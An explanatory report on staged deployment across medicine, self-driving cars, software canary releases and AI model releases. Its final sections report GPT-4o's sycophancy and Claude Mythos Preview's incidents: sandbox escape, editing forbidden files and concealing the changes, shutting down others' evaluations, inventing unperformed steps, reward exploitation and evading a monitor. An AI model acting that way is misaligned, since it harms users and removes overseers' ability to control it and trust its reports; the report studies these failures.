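AIM's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials*, from a Harvard-affiliated research program, proposes that researchers at least tell patients whenever an AI system under study may affect their care. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) cites surveys in which 63% of US adults said it was very true that they would want to know, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable with a doctor who relied on AI. In Toronto, 68% of the 44 patients and families who answered a questionnaire supported using AI in their care.

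Telling patients about a trial is much easier than asking each of them for permission, and it doesn't bias the sample if nobody can opt out. A general notice is probably enough for a purely silent trial. Hospitals should also decide beforehand what researchers will do if they see a hidden prediction that could save someone's life. Revealing it would spoil part of the trial, but withholding it could be hard to defend.

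### Shadow mode in a car

Tesla has used the term "shadow mode" since 2016 for driving software that runs in customers' cars without controlling them. The software receives the camera images and calculates how it would steer, brake or accelerate, and the car compares this with what the driver does. If the two differ enough, the car can save a short recording and send it to the company, where engineers work out which response was right and use the recording to improve the software.

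In April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, told investors how the company had trained software to predict when a car in the next lane was about to move in front of a Tesla. The company ran the software in shadow mode, collected the cases it got wrong, retrained it and repeated the process before letting the predictions influence the car. Shadow mode suited this task because the other car's behavior soon showed whether a prediction was right, and the software couldn't affect that behavior while it controlled nothing.

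Checking the software's own actions is much harder. Suppose a car is traveling at 30 miles per hour, or 44 feet per second, and the software would brake at 10 feet per second squared while the driver keeps going. After two seconds under the software's control, the car would be 20 feet behind its real position and moving at about 16 miles per hour. The cameras never recorded the street from that position. The driver behind might have stopped in time or hit the car, but the recording shows only that driver following a car that didn't brake.

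A disagreement with the human driver doesn't prove that the software is wrong either, since human drivers speed and roll through stop signs. Engineers can simulate what would have happened if the software had been driving, but the result depends on how well they have modeled the other drivers. People may also treat a driverless car differently. A pedestrian may step out because the car always yields, and a police officer may give hand signals to a car with no driver. Shadow mode can't capture these reactions because a person is still at the wheel.

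### What a clean record can show

A company can collect a lot of evidence without seeing a single serious failure. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*.

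Some of the Toronto model's results rest on too few cases to establish much. Kwong and colleagues report that it caught 100% of obstructed kidneys in girls, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, but the second trial included only six such scans. The 3/*n* rule is too rough for a sample this small, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 39% for the miss rate. A model that misses more than a third of obstructed kidneys in girls could still catch all six by chance.

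In 2013, US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate for driverless cars is no higher, a company would need them to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, who made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Miles in shadow mode don't count toward this total, because a person was driving.

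A good system could easily fail this test. Cars with half the human death rate would still average 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles, so they would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without one. The rule also requires that the miles be independent, that future roads resemble past ones, and that the software stay the same, so every substantial update weakens the case for counting the miles driven before it.

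Less severe crashes are more common than fatal ones, so companies can learn from them sooner. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found that Waymo's driverless taxis had an 85% lower rate of serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo employs the researchers, but the crash reports they used are public. The result makes a lower death rate plausible but doesn't prove it, since a system could prevent most ordinary crashes and still cause an unusual kind of fatal one.

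### Taking the driver out in California

Before removing the driver, companies let the software control the car while an employee, called a safety driver, sits ready to take over. Unlike shadow mode, this shows the results of the software's actions, at least until the safety driver intervenes. The arrangement depends on the safety driver paying attention. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on a phone.

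California requires companies to get a series of permits from two agencies to run cars without a driver. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a vehicle may use public roads without a driver, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, went through the main steps over eight years.

| What Cruise could do | Agency | Date |
|---|---|---|
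| Test with a safety driver | DMV | 2015 |
| Test without a driver | DMV | October 2020 |
| Carry passengers without a driver, free of charge | Commission | June 2021 |
| Operate commercially without a driver, at night in parts of San Francisco | DMV | September 2021 |
| Charge fares for driverless rides, under similar limits | Commission | June 2022 |
| Charge fares throughout San Francisco at any hour | Commission | August 2023 |

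It was sensible to start with night driving at no more than 30 miles per hour, because the cars met fewer people and any collision would be less severe. But a good record on quiet streets is weaker evidence of how the cars will perform on a busy afternoon, when there are more cyclists, road works and fire engines.

San Francisco officials opposed the last step. The fire department had recorded 55 cases in 2023 in which driverless cars interfered with its work. On August 10, the commission voted three to one to approve the wider service for both Cruise and Waymo. The next evening, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the street and blocked traffic, which the company blamed on wireless congestion from a music festival. On August 17, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. The next day, eight days after the commission's vote, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise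 agreed.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software misinterpreted the crash as a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

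Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, but a human driver who had just run over someone would be much more likely to stay put and get out to look. Shadow mode would have been a poor way to find this fault, because a recording of a human driver would end with the car standing still. Engineers would have had to imagine the situation and simulate it to test the decision.

When Cruise met state and federal regulators the next day, more than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging. The DMV said that Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The DMV received the full video on October 13. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that employees had meant to play the full video but that a poor internet connection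 had probably interfered. None of them told the DMV about the dragging aloud.

Twenty-two days after the crash, on October 24, the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the suspension returned it to an earlier stage. The commission also suspended the permit it had issued to Cruise, and on October 26 Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide.

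In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report about the crash with federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the next month. Within weeks of the crash, Cruise had recalled 950 cars to fix the software fault. But a permit system that relies on companies to report their own failures can't work well if a company hides them.

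### Waymo, Tesla and the rules by late 2026

Waymo kept the permission it received in August 2023 and expanded to other cities. A power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 showed why the assumption of independent miles matters. The failure turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first. So many asked at once that replies were slow, and cars stood still in the street. Handling a single broken traffic light a thousand times gives little evidence about how the cars will handle a whole district without power.

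In Austin, Texas, Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times in the autumn of 2025. The school district noticed because its buses carry cameras, and it reported further violations after Waymo updated the software. Waymo issued a recall in December.

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reports that the fleet has driven one million miles without supervision and that Waymo is ahead by 200 million. Even if Tesla's million miles included no deaths, they would rule out only death rates more than 275 times the human rate. Waymo's total is closer to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal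 crashes that other drivers caused.

In July 2026, Tesla was testing its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, on public roads in Austin. *Elon Musk's Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* (Curry, 2026) reports that new federal rules could make such cars easier to deploy. Because the Cybercab has no steering wheel, Tesla cannot roll back to using safety drivers, as Cruise could after its crash. If the software has a serious fault, Tesla can update it or take the cars off the road.

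States differ in how quickly they let a fleet grow. Popa (2026), in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*, reported on August 19 that the state had limited Tesla to 10 cars, capped their speed at 45 miles per hour, and barred them from picking up passengers at the airport. The next day, the Nevada Transportation Authority authorized Tesla to run up to 5,000 cars in and around Las Vegas in its first 12 months, and Waymo up to 1,000. The 10-car and 5,000-car limits may belong to separate permissions. The approvals come with conditions on where and how the cars operate (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications*, 2026). But a limit of 5,000 for the whole first year doesn't require a company to stop at 100 or 500 cars and show its results, as a gradual software rollout would.

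California still uses successive permits and has extended them to heavy trucks. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that in August 2026 Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test them, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed. The DMV's April 2025 draft of those rules required 500,000 test miles at each stage for heavy trucks and 50,000 for cars. By the 3/*n* rule, 500,000 miles without a serious failure would show that such failures happen less than once in about 167,000 miles. This requirement would screen out a truck that often makes dangerous mistakes but would show almost nothing about whether driverless trucks kill fewer people than human drivers do.

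## Canary releases: Knight Capital in 2012 and CrowdStrike in 2024

A software company can install a new version on a few thousand machines and compare them with the rest within minutes, whereas a robotaxi company needs months of driving to learn whether its cars are safe enough to add more. The software company can therefore check most changes this way. The trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 and the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 each put a change into live use without making that comparison, and both failures were very expensive.

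### How the comparison works

In a canary release, engineers run the new version on a small group of machines and compare it with a control group on the old version. Before starting, they decide what to measure, how much worse than the control group the new version may perform, and how long to collect data before widening the release.

The control group matters because conditions change over time. If engineers replaced the software everywhere on a Monday and compared the results with the weekend's, they couldn't distinguish a fault in the new version from ordinary Monday traffic. Google also warns against measurements that cover a longer period than the canary. If a canary lasts 30 minutes but the error count covers the past hour, the new version can fail the test because of errors that happened before anyone installed it. The two groups may also share a database, so a faulty canary can slow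 the control too and hide the fault from the comparison. Engineers therefore also need some absolute limits on what they measure.

Google has automated much of this. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a program that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day, using at least five minutes of data for each. It runs checks, such as whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control, and a single failed check normally fails the release. Other tools combine the measurements into a score. *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to the open-source release tool Spinnaker, suggests starting with a pass mark of 95 and a lower threshold of 75, then adjusting both.

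Google's program also learns what is normal for each service, so it doesn't keep blocking a harmless change. But if engineers assume a failed check is a false alarm and keep retrying, the program eventually treats dangerous behavior as normal.

### What a small canary can miss

Suppose a company with 10 million machines releases an update that crashes every machine that receives it. Updating them all at once would crash all 10 million, but starting with a canary of 0.1% would crash only 10,000, provided that the company notices the problem before widening the release. More generally, the expected number of machines harmed is the total number of machines times the share in the canary times the probability that the update harms any one machine.

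A smaller canary would harm fewer machines, but it would also miss more faults. The table compares a fault that crashes every machine with one that crashes 1 in 100,000.

| Share of machines in the canary | Machines crashed if the fault affects all of them | Chance of at least one crash if the fault affects 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 63% |
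| 10% | 1,000,000 | over 99.9% |

With the 0.1% canary, the company would probably miss the rarer fault, which would then crash about 100 machines on full release. By the 3/*n* rule, if none of the 10,000 canary machines crashed, the company could rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. A fault at that rate could still crash 3,000 of 10 million machines.

Even when machines in the canary crash, engineers may not be able to tell whether the update is responsible. If one machine in 1,000 crashes on an ordinary day, a canary of 10,000 machines will have about 10 crashes a day, give or take three. An update that makes crashes 10% more common would add one, which is too small a change to notice against the usual variation. On full release to 10 million machines, the same update would add 1,000 crashes a day.

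A canary of any size can miss a delayed fault. Suppose the company expands an update from 0.1% of machines to 1%, 10% and 100% at hourly intervals, and the update crashes each machine four hours after installation. Every machine would have the update an hour before the first crash. If the company waited a day at each step, only the first 10,000 machines would crash, but every good update would take three days to reach everyone.

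On October 29, 2025, a fault disrupted Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for delivering websites and applications to users. An incompatible configuration passed every health check in a staged rollout because the failure happened only after the checks. InfoQ (2025) reports that the disruption lasted nearly nine hours and affected Microsoft 365 and Xbox Live.

Other faults need a trigger that never occurs during the canary. On May 29, 2025, Google began releasing new code, region by region, for checking customers' usage limits, according to the company's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025). The faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. On June 12 someone did, and Google's cloud services began returning errors. Google had released the code in stages, but it copied such policy data around the world almost instantly, according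 to the report as reposted by Ventrata, a customer.

Canary releases are still worth having. The navigation company Waze estimates that they can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*.

### Knight Capital: the server that nobody updated

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, the New York Stock Exchange was due to open a program for small investors' orders. Knight had written new code for the program in SMARS, a system that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated what happened next and published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of them.

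The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Knight reused Power Peg's activation marker for the new function. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, without retesting Power Peg afterward. If an order with the marker reached a server that still had the old code, that server would therefore keep trading without a limit.

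Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers each day. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The schedule resembled a canary release but could provide little evidence of how the code would perform, because the exchange's program had not opened yet, so the updated servers had none of its orders to process.

At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began sending emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to Knight staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Staff had almost an hour and a half to find the missed server before the market opened.

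Once the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones.

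Knight's unexplained trades went into an account with a $2 million position limit that could have contained the problem, but no software blocked orders when the account exceeded it. Knight's unwanted positions came to about 3,300 times the limit. When the market opened, senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

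While SMARS was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, presumably because they suspected the most recent change, which is usually a good guess. But orders were still arriving with the marker, and now the old code on those servers responded to it as well. The earlier software had run without this problem because nobody was sending orders with that marker. If the staff had compared the eight servers, they would have seen that the trouble came from the one without the new code. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the losses even if nobody understood the cause, but Knight had given its staff no procedure for deciding when to do that.

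Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011 it used test data for a weekend disaster drill, and on Monday one of its trading desks kept using the data to quote real prices. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. As with NORAD's simulated attack, practice data had reached a live system. Knight fixed that system and added a check of the test data to its drill procedure, but it did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

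### CrowdStrike: 20 values instead of 21

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches for attacks from inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company released new versions of the program in stages, but it sent content updates, small files that define the suspicious behavior to look for, to all customers at once. It classed these updates as configuration data, not code.

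On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a program version from February. For one kind of check, the program's definitions listed 21 pieces of information, but the code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for months because every test and earlier update accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never looked it up. The July file was the first to require a particular value there, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

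More testing of the same kind would not have helped, since all 12 automated test cases also accepted any value in the 21st position. A separate tool checked each file before release, but it was designed on the assumption that the program would supply all 21 values. The earlier live updates had gone well, but their success was good evidence only about similar files, and this one was different.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated that the file had crashed 8.5 million Windows machines by then. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 0.1% of those machines, about 8,500 would have crashed. Canary releases work best for faults like this one, which crashed machines soon after they loaded the file and was impossible to mistake for normal behavior.

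Even so, a crashed computer may not be able to report an error, so CrowdStrike's staff would have had to notice that the canary machines had stopped contacting the company. They would have had to count those machines separately, because the total number in contact normally varies by about 1% from week to week, and the loss of a 0.1% canary would not have stood out.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet downloaded it. It did much less for those that had already crashed. Falcon loads early when a computer starts, so many machines crashed again before they could receive a correction, and people had to repair them by hand. By July 29, ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of machines were back online.

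CrowdStrike had little reason to rush this update. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the update as part of regular operations, intended to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so a few hours' delay would probably have done customers little harm. Speed matters more when an update defends against a new attack, since customers remain exposed until they receive it. CrowdStrike now sends each content update to a canary and then to progressively larger groups, with a waiting period after each step, and lets customers choose when and where to install it.

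### Changes that bypass the stages

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a similar outage on December 5, 2025. To protect customers against a newly disclosed software flaw, its engineers were gradually increasing the amount of data that their security filter could examine across its servers. During this rollout they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they switched it off, since they didn't need it. This second change went through a system that reached every server within seconds, and it triggered a bug that had been in an older part of the software for years (Cloudflare, 2025). The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

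The gradual rollout revealed the problem with the tool before the main change had been made everywhere. The engineers then switched the tool off, but they did not roll out that change in stages. They probably saw little risk, because the tool had no effect on customers and they had used the same off switch many times. But they had never used it on this type of rule. Switching something off is also a change, and it can put software into a state that nobody has tested.

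Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the company released new software to its own employees first, then to growing shares of customers, starting with those who used the free service. Changes to settings skipped all of these stages. This gap had contributed to an outage of more than two hours on November 18, and Cloudflare was still fixing it when the December outage happened.

People can also override a gate that works. On October 9, 2025, Microsoft's protection system stopped a faulty Azure configuration, but a manual override let it through to the next stage. The configuration disrupted service, mainly in Europe and Africa.

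A company can't simply remove its fast route, because it may need one to stop something harmful. Cloudflare's December outage ended about a minute after engineers reversed the change. A reasonable compromise is to stage all ordinary changes, including small ones, and keep the fast route for emergencies. In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that most of its internal configuration changes now spread gradually and roll back automatically if measurements get worse.

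### When there is nothing good to return to

One of Cloudflare's safety improvements caused another outage. On February 20, 2026, the company automated the risky manual job of removing internet address blocks that customers no longer wanted it to handle. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the automated task was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but a bug made it request every block and begin deleting them all. Cloudflare's test environment had not revealed the bug, partly because its made-up data was inadequate.

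The task worked through the list gradually, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks (25%) had gone offline. At that rate it would have removed them all in a little over three hours. The release was slow but had no gate, because the task didn't have to pass a health check before moving on to the next block. The slow pace helped only because people noticed the failures and intervened.

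Stopping the task did not restore the blocks. Many customers could put theirs back online themselves, but for about 300 blocks the task had also deleted the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services. Engineers needed more than four hours after stopping the task to restore everything. They still had the old software but could not quickly recover the old data. Cloudflare said it would start saving copies of this data so that it could restore an earlier state almost immediately.

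Saved copies can fail too. Microsoft kept a "last known good" version of its Azure configuration for this purpose, but on October 29 the faulty configuration passed all the checks, so the system saved it as the new last known good version. A company that keeps only one such copy should wait to replace it until the new version has run for longer than the slowest expected fault takes to appear. Keeping several older copies is safer, because nobody knows in advance how long the slowest fault will take.

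### The European rule for trading algorithms

The European Union requires investment firms to introduce trading algorithms under controls that address many of Knight's mistakes. The rule is Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018. The adopted text, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), sets three main conditions for a new algorithm:

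- The firm must test it in an environment separate from the one in which it trades.
- A person designated by senior management must authorize its deployment, and any substantial update.
- Before deployment, the firm must set limits on how many financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions, and how many markets it uses.

Like a canary release, the limits restrict how much a fault can cost, but they involve no control group and don't help the firm find the fault. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. If software had enforced the $2 million limit on its account, a loss of the same proportion would have been about $140,000. The regulation calls for "cautious limits" but gives no figures and doesn't specify what evidence a firm needs before raising the limits.

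Approval by a named person would have helped Knight less. The regulation requires someone to review a significant change before the firm makes it. Knight's new code worked, so a reviewer could reasonably have approved it. The mistake came during installation, so Knight needed someone to check all eight servers afterward.

A less prominent provision would probably have stopped Knight's trading much sooner. It requires the system to shut off an algorithm automatically after it has executed its strategy a preset number of times, and to keep it off until a designated employee turns it back on. The provision also specifies who may approve a restart, which OpenAI had not made public after its July incident. Firms must also be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and their monitoring must produce alerts within five seconds. However, canceling orders can't reverse completed trades,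 and a prompt alert doesn't help if nobody reads it, as with Knight's 97 emails.

Firms set their own limits and assess their own compliance every year, and national authorities supervise them. In February, ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, published a briefing to reduce differences in how these authorities supervise firms. It includes a section on AI in trading. The briefing is not binding, but the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

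Knight's case gives some reason to doubt self-assessment. The United States already had a rule requiring brokers to prevent mistaken orders, and Knight concluded in its own 2011 review that it complied. The review mostly listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not cover what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight later paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under that rule. This was less than 3% of what the firm had lost in 45 minutes of trading.

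## Limited releases of AI models: GPT-2, GPT-4o and Claude Mythos Preview

Software companies usually stage a release by the number of machines that receive it, but AI companies have found other ways. In 2019, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, starting with the weakest. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations two months before it offered a similar model to everyone. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in a small trial with real users, but the company withdrew it within days.

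### GPT-2, one size at a time

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it, often in fluent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest version, which had 124 million weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine what a model writes. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI said it worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse.

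Between releases, OpenAI let outside researchers study the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version averaged 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI released the 774-million version in August, so the public already had most of the improvement, which weakened the case for holding back the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized the full model's text about 95% of the time, which it considered too unreliable to use alone. If a detector is right 95% of the time and one post in 100 is machine-written, about five in six of the posts it flags were written by people.

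Many researchers objected that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, gained publicity by doing so and kept academics from checking its claims. The delay also protected the public only until someone else built an equivalent model. In August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own full-size version, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Mythos* that GPT-2 was harmless but that the concern was reasonable at the time. That seems a fair way to judge a gate, since OpenAI had to decide before it knew the outcome.

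A developer can't take back model weights once it has published them. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's servers, copy it and train it further, including to remove safeguards. If OpenAI had discovered a dangerous use in June, it could have canceled the August release, but it couldn't have recalled the copies people already had. In November it reported no strong evidence of misuse, but this offered limited reassurance because OpenAI couldn't see what people were doing with their copies.

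Starting with the smallest version was sensible because no step could be undone. But a small model's being harmless is limited evidence that a larger one will be, just as the low doses at Rennes were limited evidence about higher ones. The larger model may be able to do things the small one can't.

### GPT-4o: the testers and the numbers

ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own servers, so the company can replace the model for everyone. It had to do this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with them when it shouldn't have, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

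OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the release. Automated tests measured skills such as math and coding, as well as personality. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked with the model in what the company called "vibe checks". OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'.

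The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, mostly in its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It released the update because of the favorable results, despite the testers' unease, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

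The A/B test was a poor check on this particular update. The update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI used the same kind of rating to help score the model in the test. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings will produce more of it, and the result will look like an improvement in the test. A larger test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The ratings were not the only cause. OpenAI believes several changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

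OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had shown that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first note on the problem. The rollback restored the old model but couldn't reverse decisions that people had made on the new one's advice. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it, so users had no particular reason to be more skeptical that weekend.

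OpenAI then changed its process so that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can block a launch even when staff can't measure them precisely. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version first, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first note short on detail, compared the longer account to a good postmortem of a service outage.

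A vague objection is harder to weigh, because OpenAI gives no figures on how often its testers had disliked earlier updates that turned out well. If they dislike half of all updates, letting them block any release would stop many good ones. A more practical rule is to treat their unease as a reason to design another test. OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples and then given both versions of the model a few dozen conversations in which a user proposes a bad idea. That would have taken perhaps a day or two and would probably have exposed the problem.

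### One day of checks before internal use

Anthropic placed its first gate for Mythos Preview earlier, before most of its own staff could use the model. It had previously let staff use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Because of early signs that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, the company worried that the model might damage internal systems and added a 24-hour check.

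By then, Anthropic had already seen problems in training. In February, the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its work, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It also added too many disclaimers, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the tasks. This kind of rollback restores the model itself, whereas OpenAI's repair in July 2026 restored only the service its agents had broken into.

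Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the 24-hour check. Only a small group could use the model while specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen assessments at once. They gave it a week's worth of real staff requests to coding agents, and tested a version with its awareness of being evaluated suppressed. Security specialists pressed it to steal model weights and cryptographic keys, and it refused. The team found that it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden tasks without alerting a monitor, and that it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out. But they found no sign of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and internal use began on February 24.

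### What internal use revealed

Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down every other user's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. It also posted an employee's technical material on a public web page against that person's wishes. In another incident, it found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then kept the changes out of the project's history.

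In one incident, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model succeeded, and the researcher received an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model also published details of its method on several obscure public websites.

The check had missed the worst of this behavior partly because it was rare. Attempts to conceal a violation appeared in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, so by the 3/*n* rule, Anthropic would have needed at least 300,000 interactions for a 95% chance of seeing one. The behavior also tended to occur in long sessions on computers connected to a network, which the automated tests couldn't imitate well. Restricting access to a few people made the check safer but gave the model less varied work. Anthropic adds that the short deadline encouraged the team to focus on the most obvious failures.

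The training records had contained some warning. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions and reach the internet, and in about 0.01% it succeeded. Each time, it used the connection only to complete its task. Anthropic was concerned about similar behavior in training but could not tell how it would carry over to real work. It found out by monitoring internal use, and adjusted the training several times in response. The company reports no equally severe behavior in the final version.

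Anthropic considers Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model up to that time and probably the one that posed the greatest alignment risk. Both can be true because people trust a more reliable model with more work. Suppose a new model takes half as many harmful actions per task as the old one, but staff give it four times as many tasks without supervision. The number of harmful actions doubles, and each may do more damage because the model is more skilled.

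### Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not offer Mythos Preview to the general public. Its main reason was that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to organizations that maintain important software, but only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's written safety policy did not require this restriction.

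Anthropic used classifiers to watch for three kinds of activity: activity that almost never has an innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm; developing a working attack, which sometimes has one; and looking for flaws, which usually does. The classifiers reported all three but blocked none, so that trusted defenders could work freely. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its choice of partners to prevent misuse, and would have discovered a dishonest employee at one of them only after the misuse had happened.

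This arrangement resembled shadow mode for the classifiers. Anthropic could see which legitimate security work would trigger them before it used such classifiers to block anyone. But the partners were not typical customers, so their work would have revealed more about false alarms than about how well the classifiers detected attackers.

Vetting the partners did not reduce the risk that the model itself would act recklessly. Anthropic urged them not to use it where a mistake could be hard to reverse, but did not enforce this with a technical limit. Pilots with outside partners had produced no reports of serious incidents, but they may have been too small to reveal any, since much wider use by Anthropic's own staff had produced only a few dozen.

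### How large was the jump?

A company that withholds a product because it is powerful also advertises that power, as critics said of GPT-2. Anthropic's published results for Claude Mythos Preview show a large improvement in exploiting software flaws and a smaller one in finding known flaws.

In each of a test's 1,507 tasks, a model receives a general description of a known flaw and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview succeeded in 83% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 in 67%. The difference was much larger when the models had to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded reliably.

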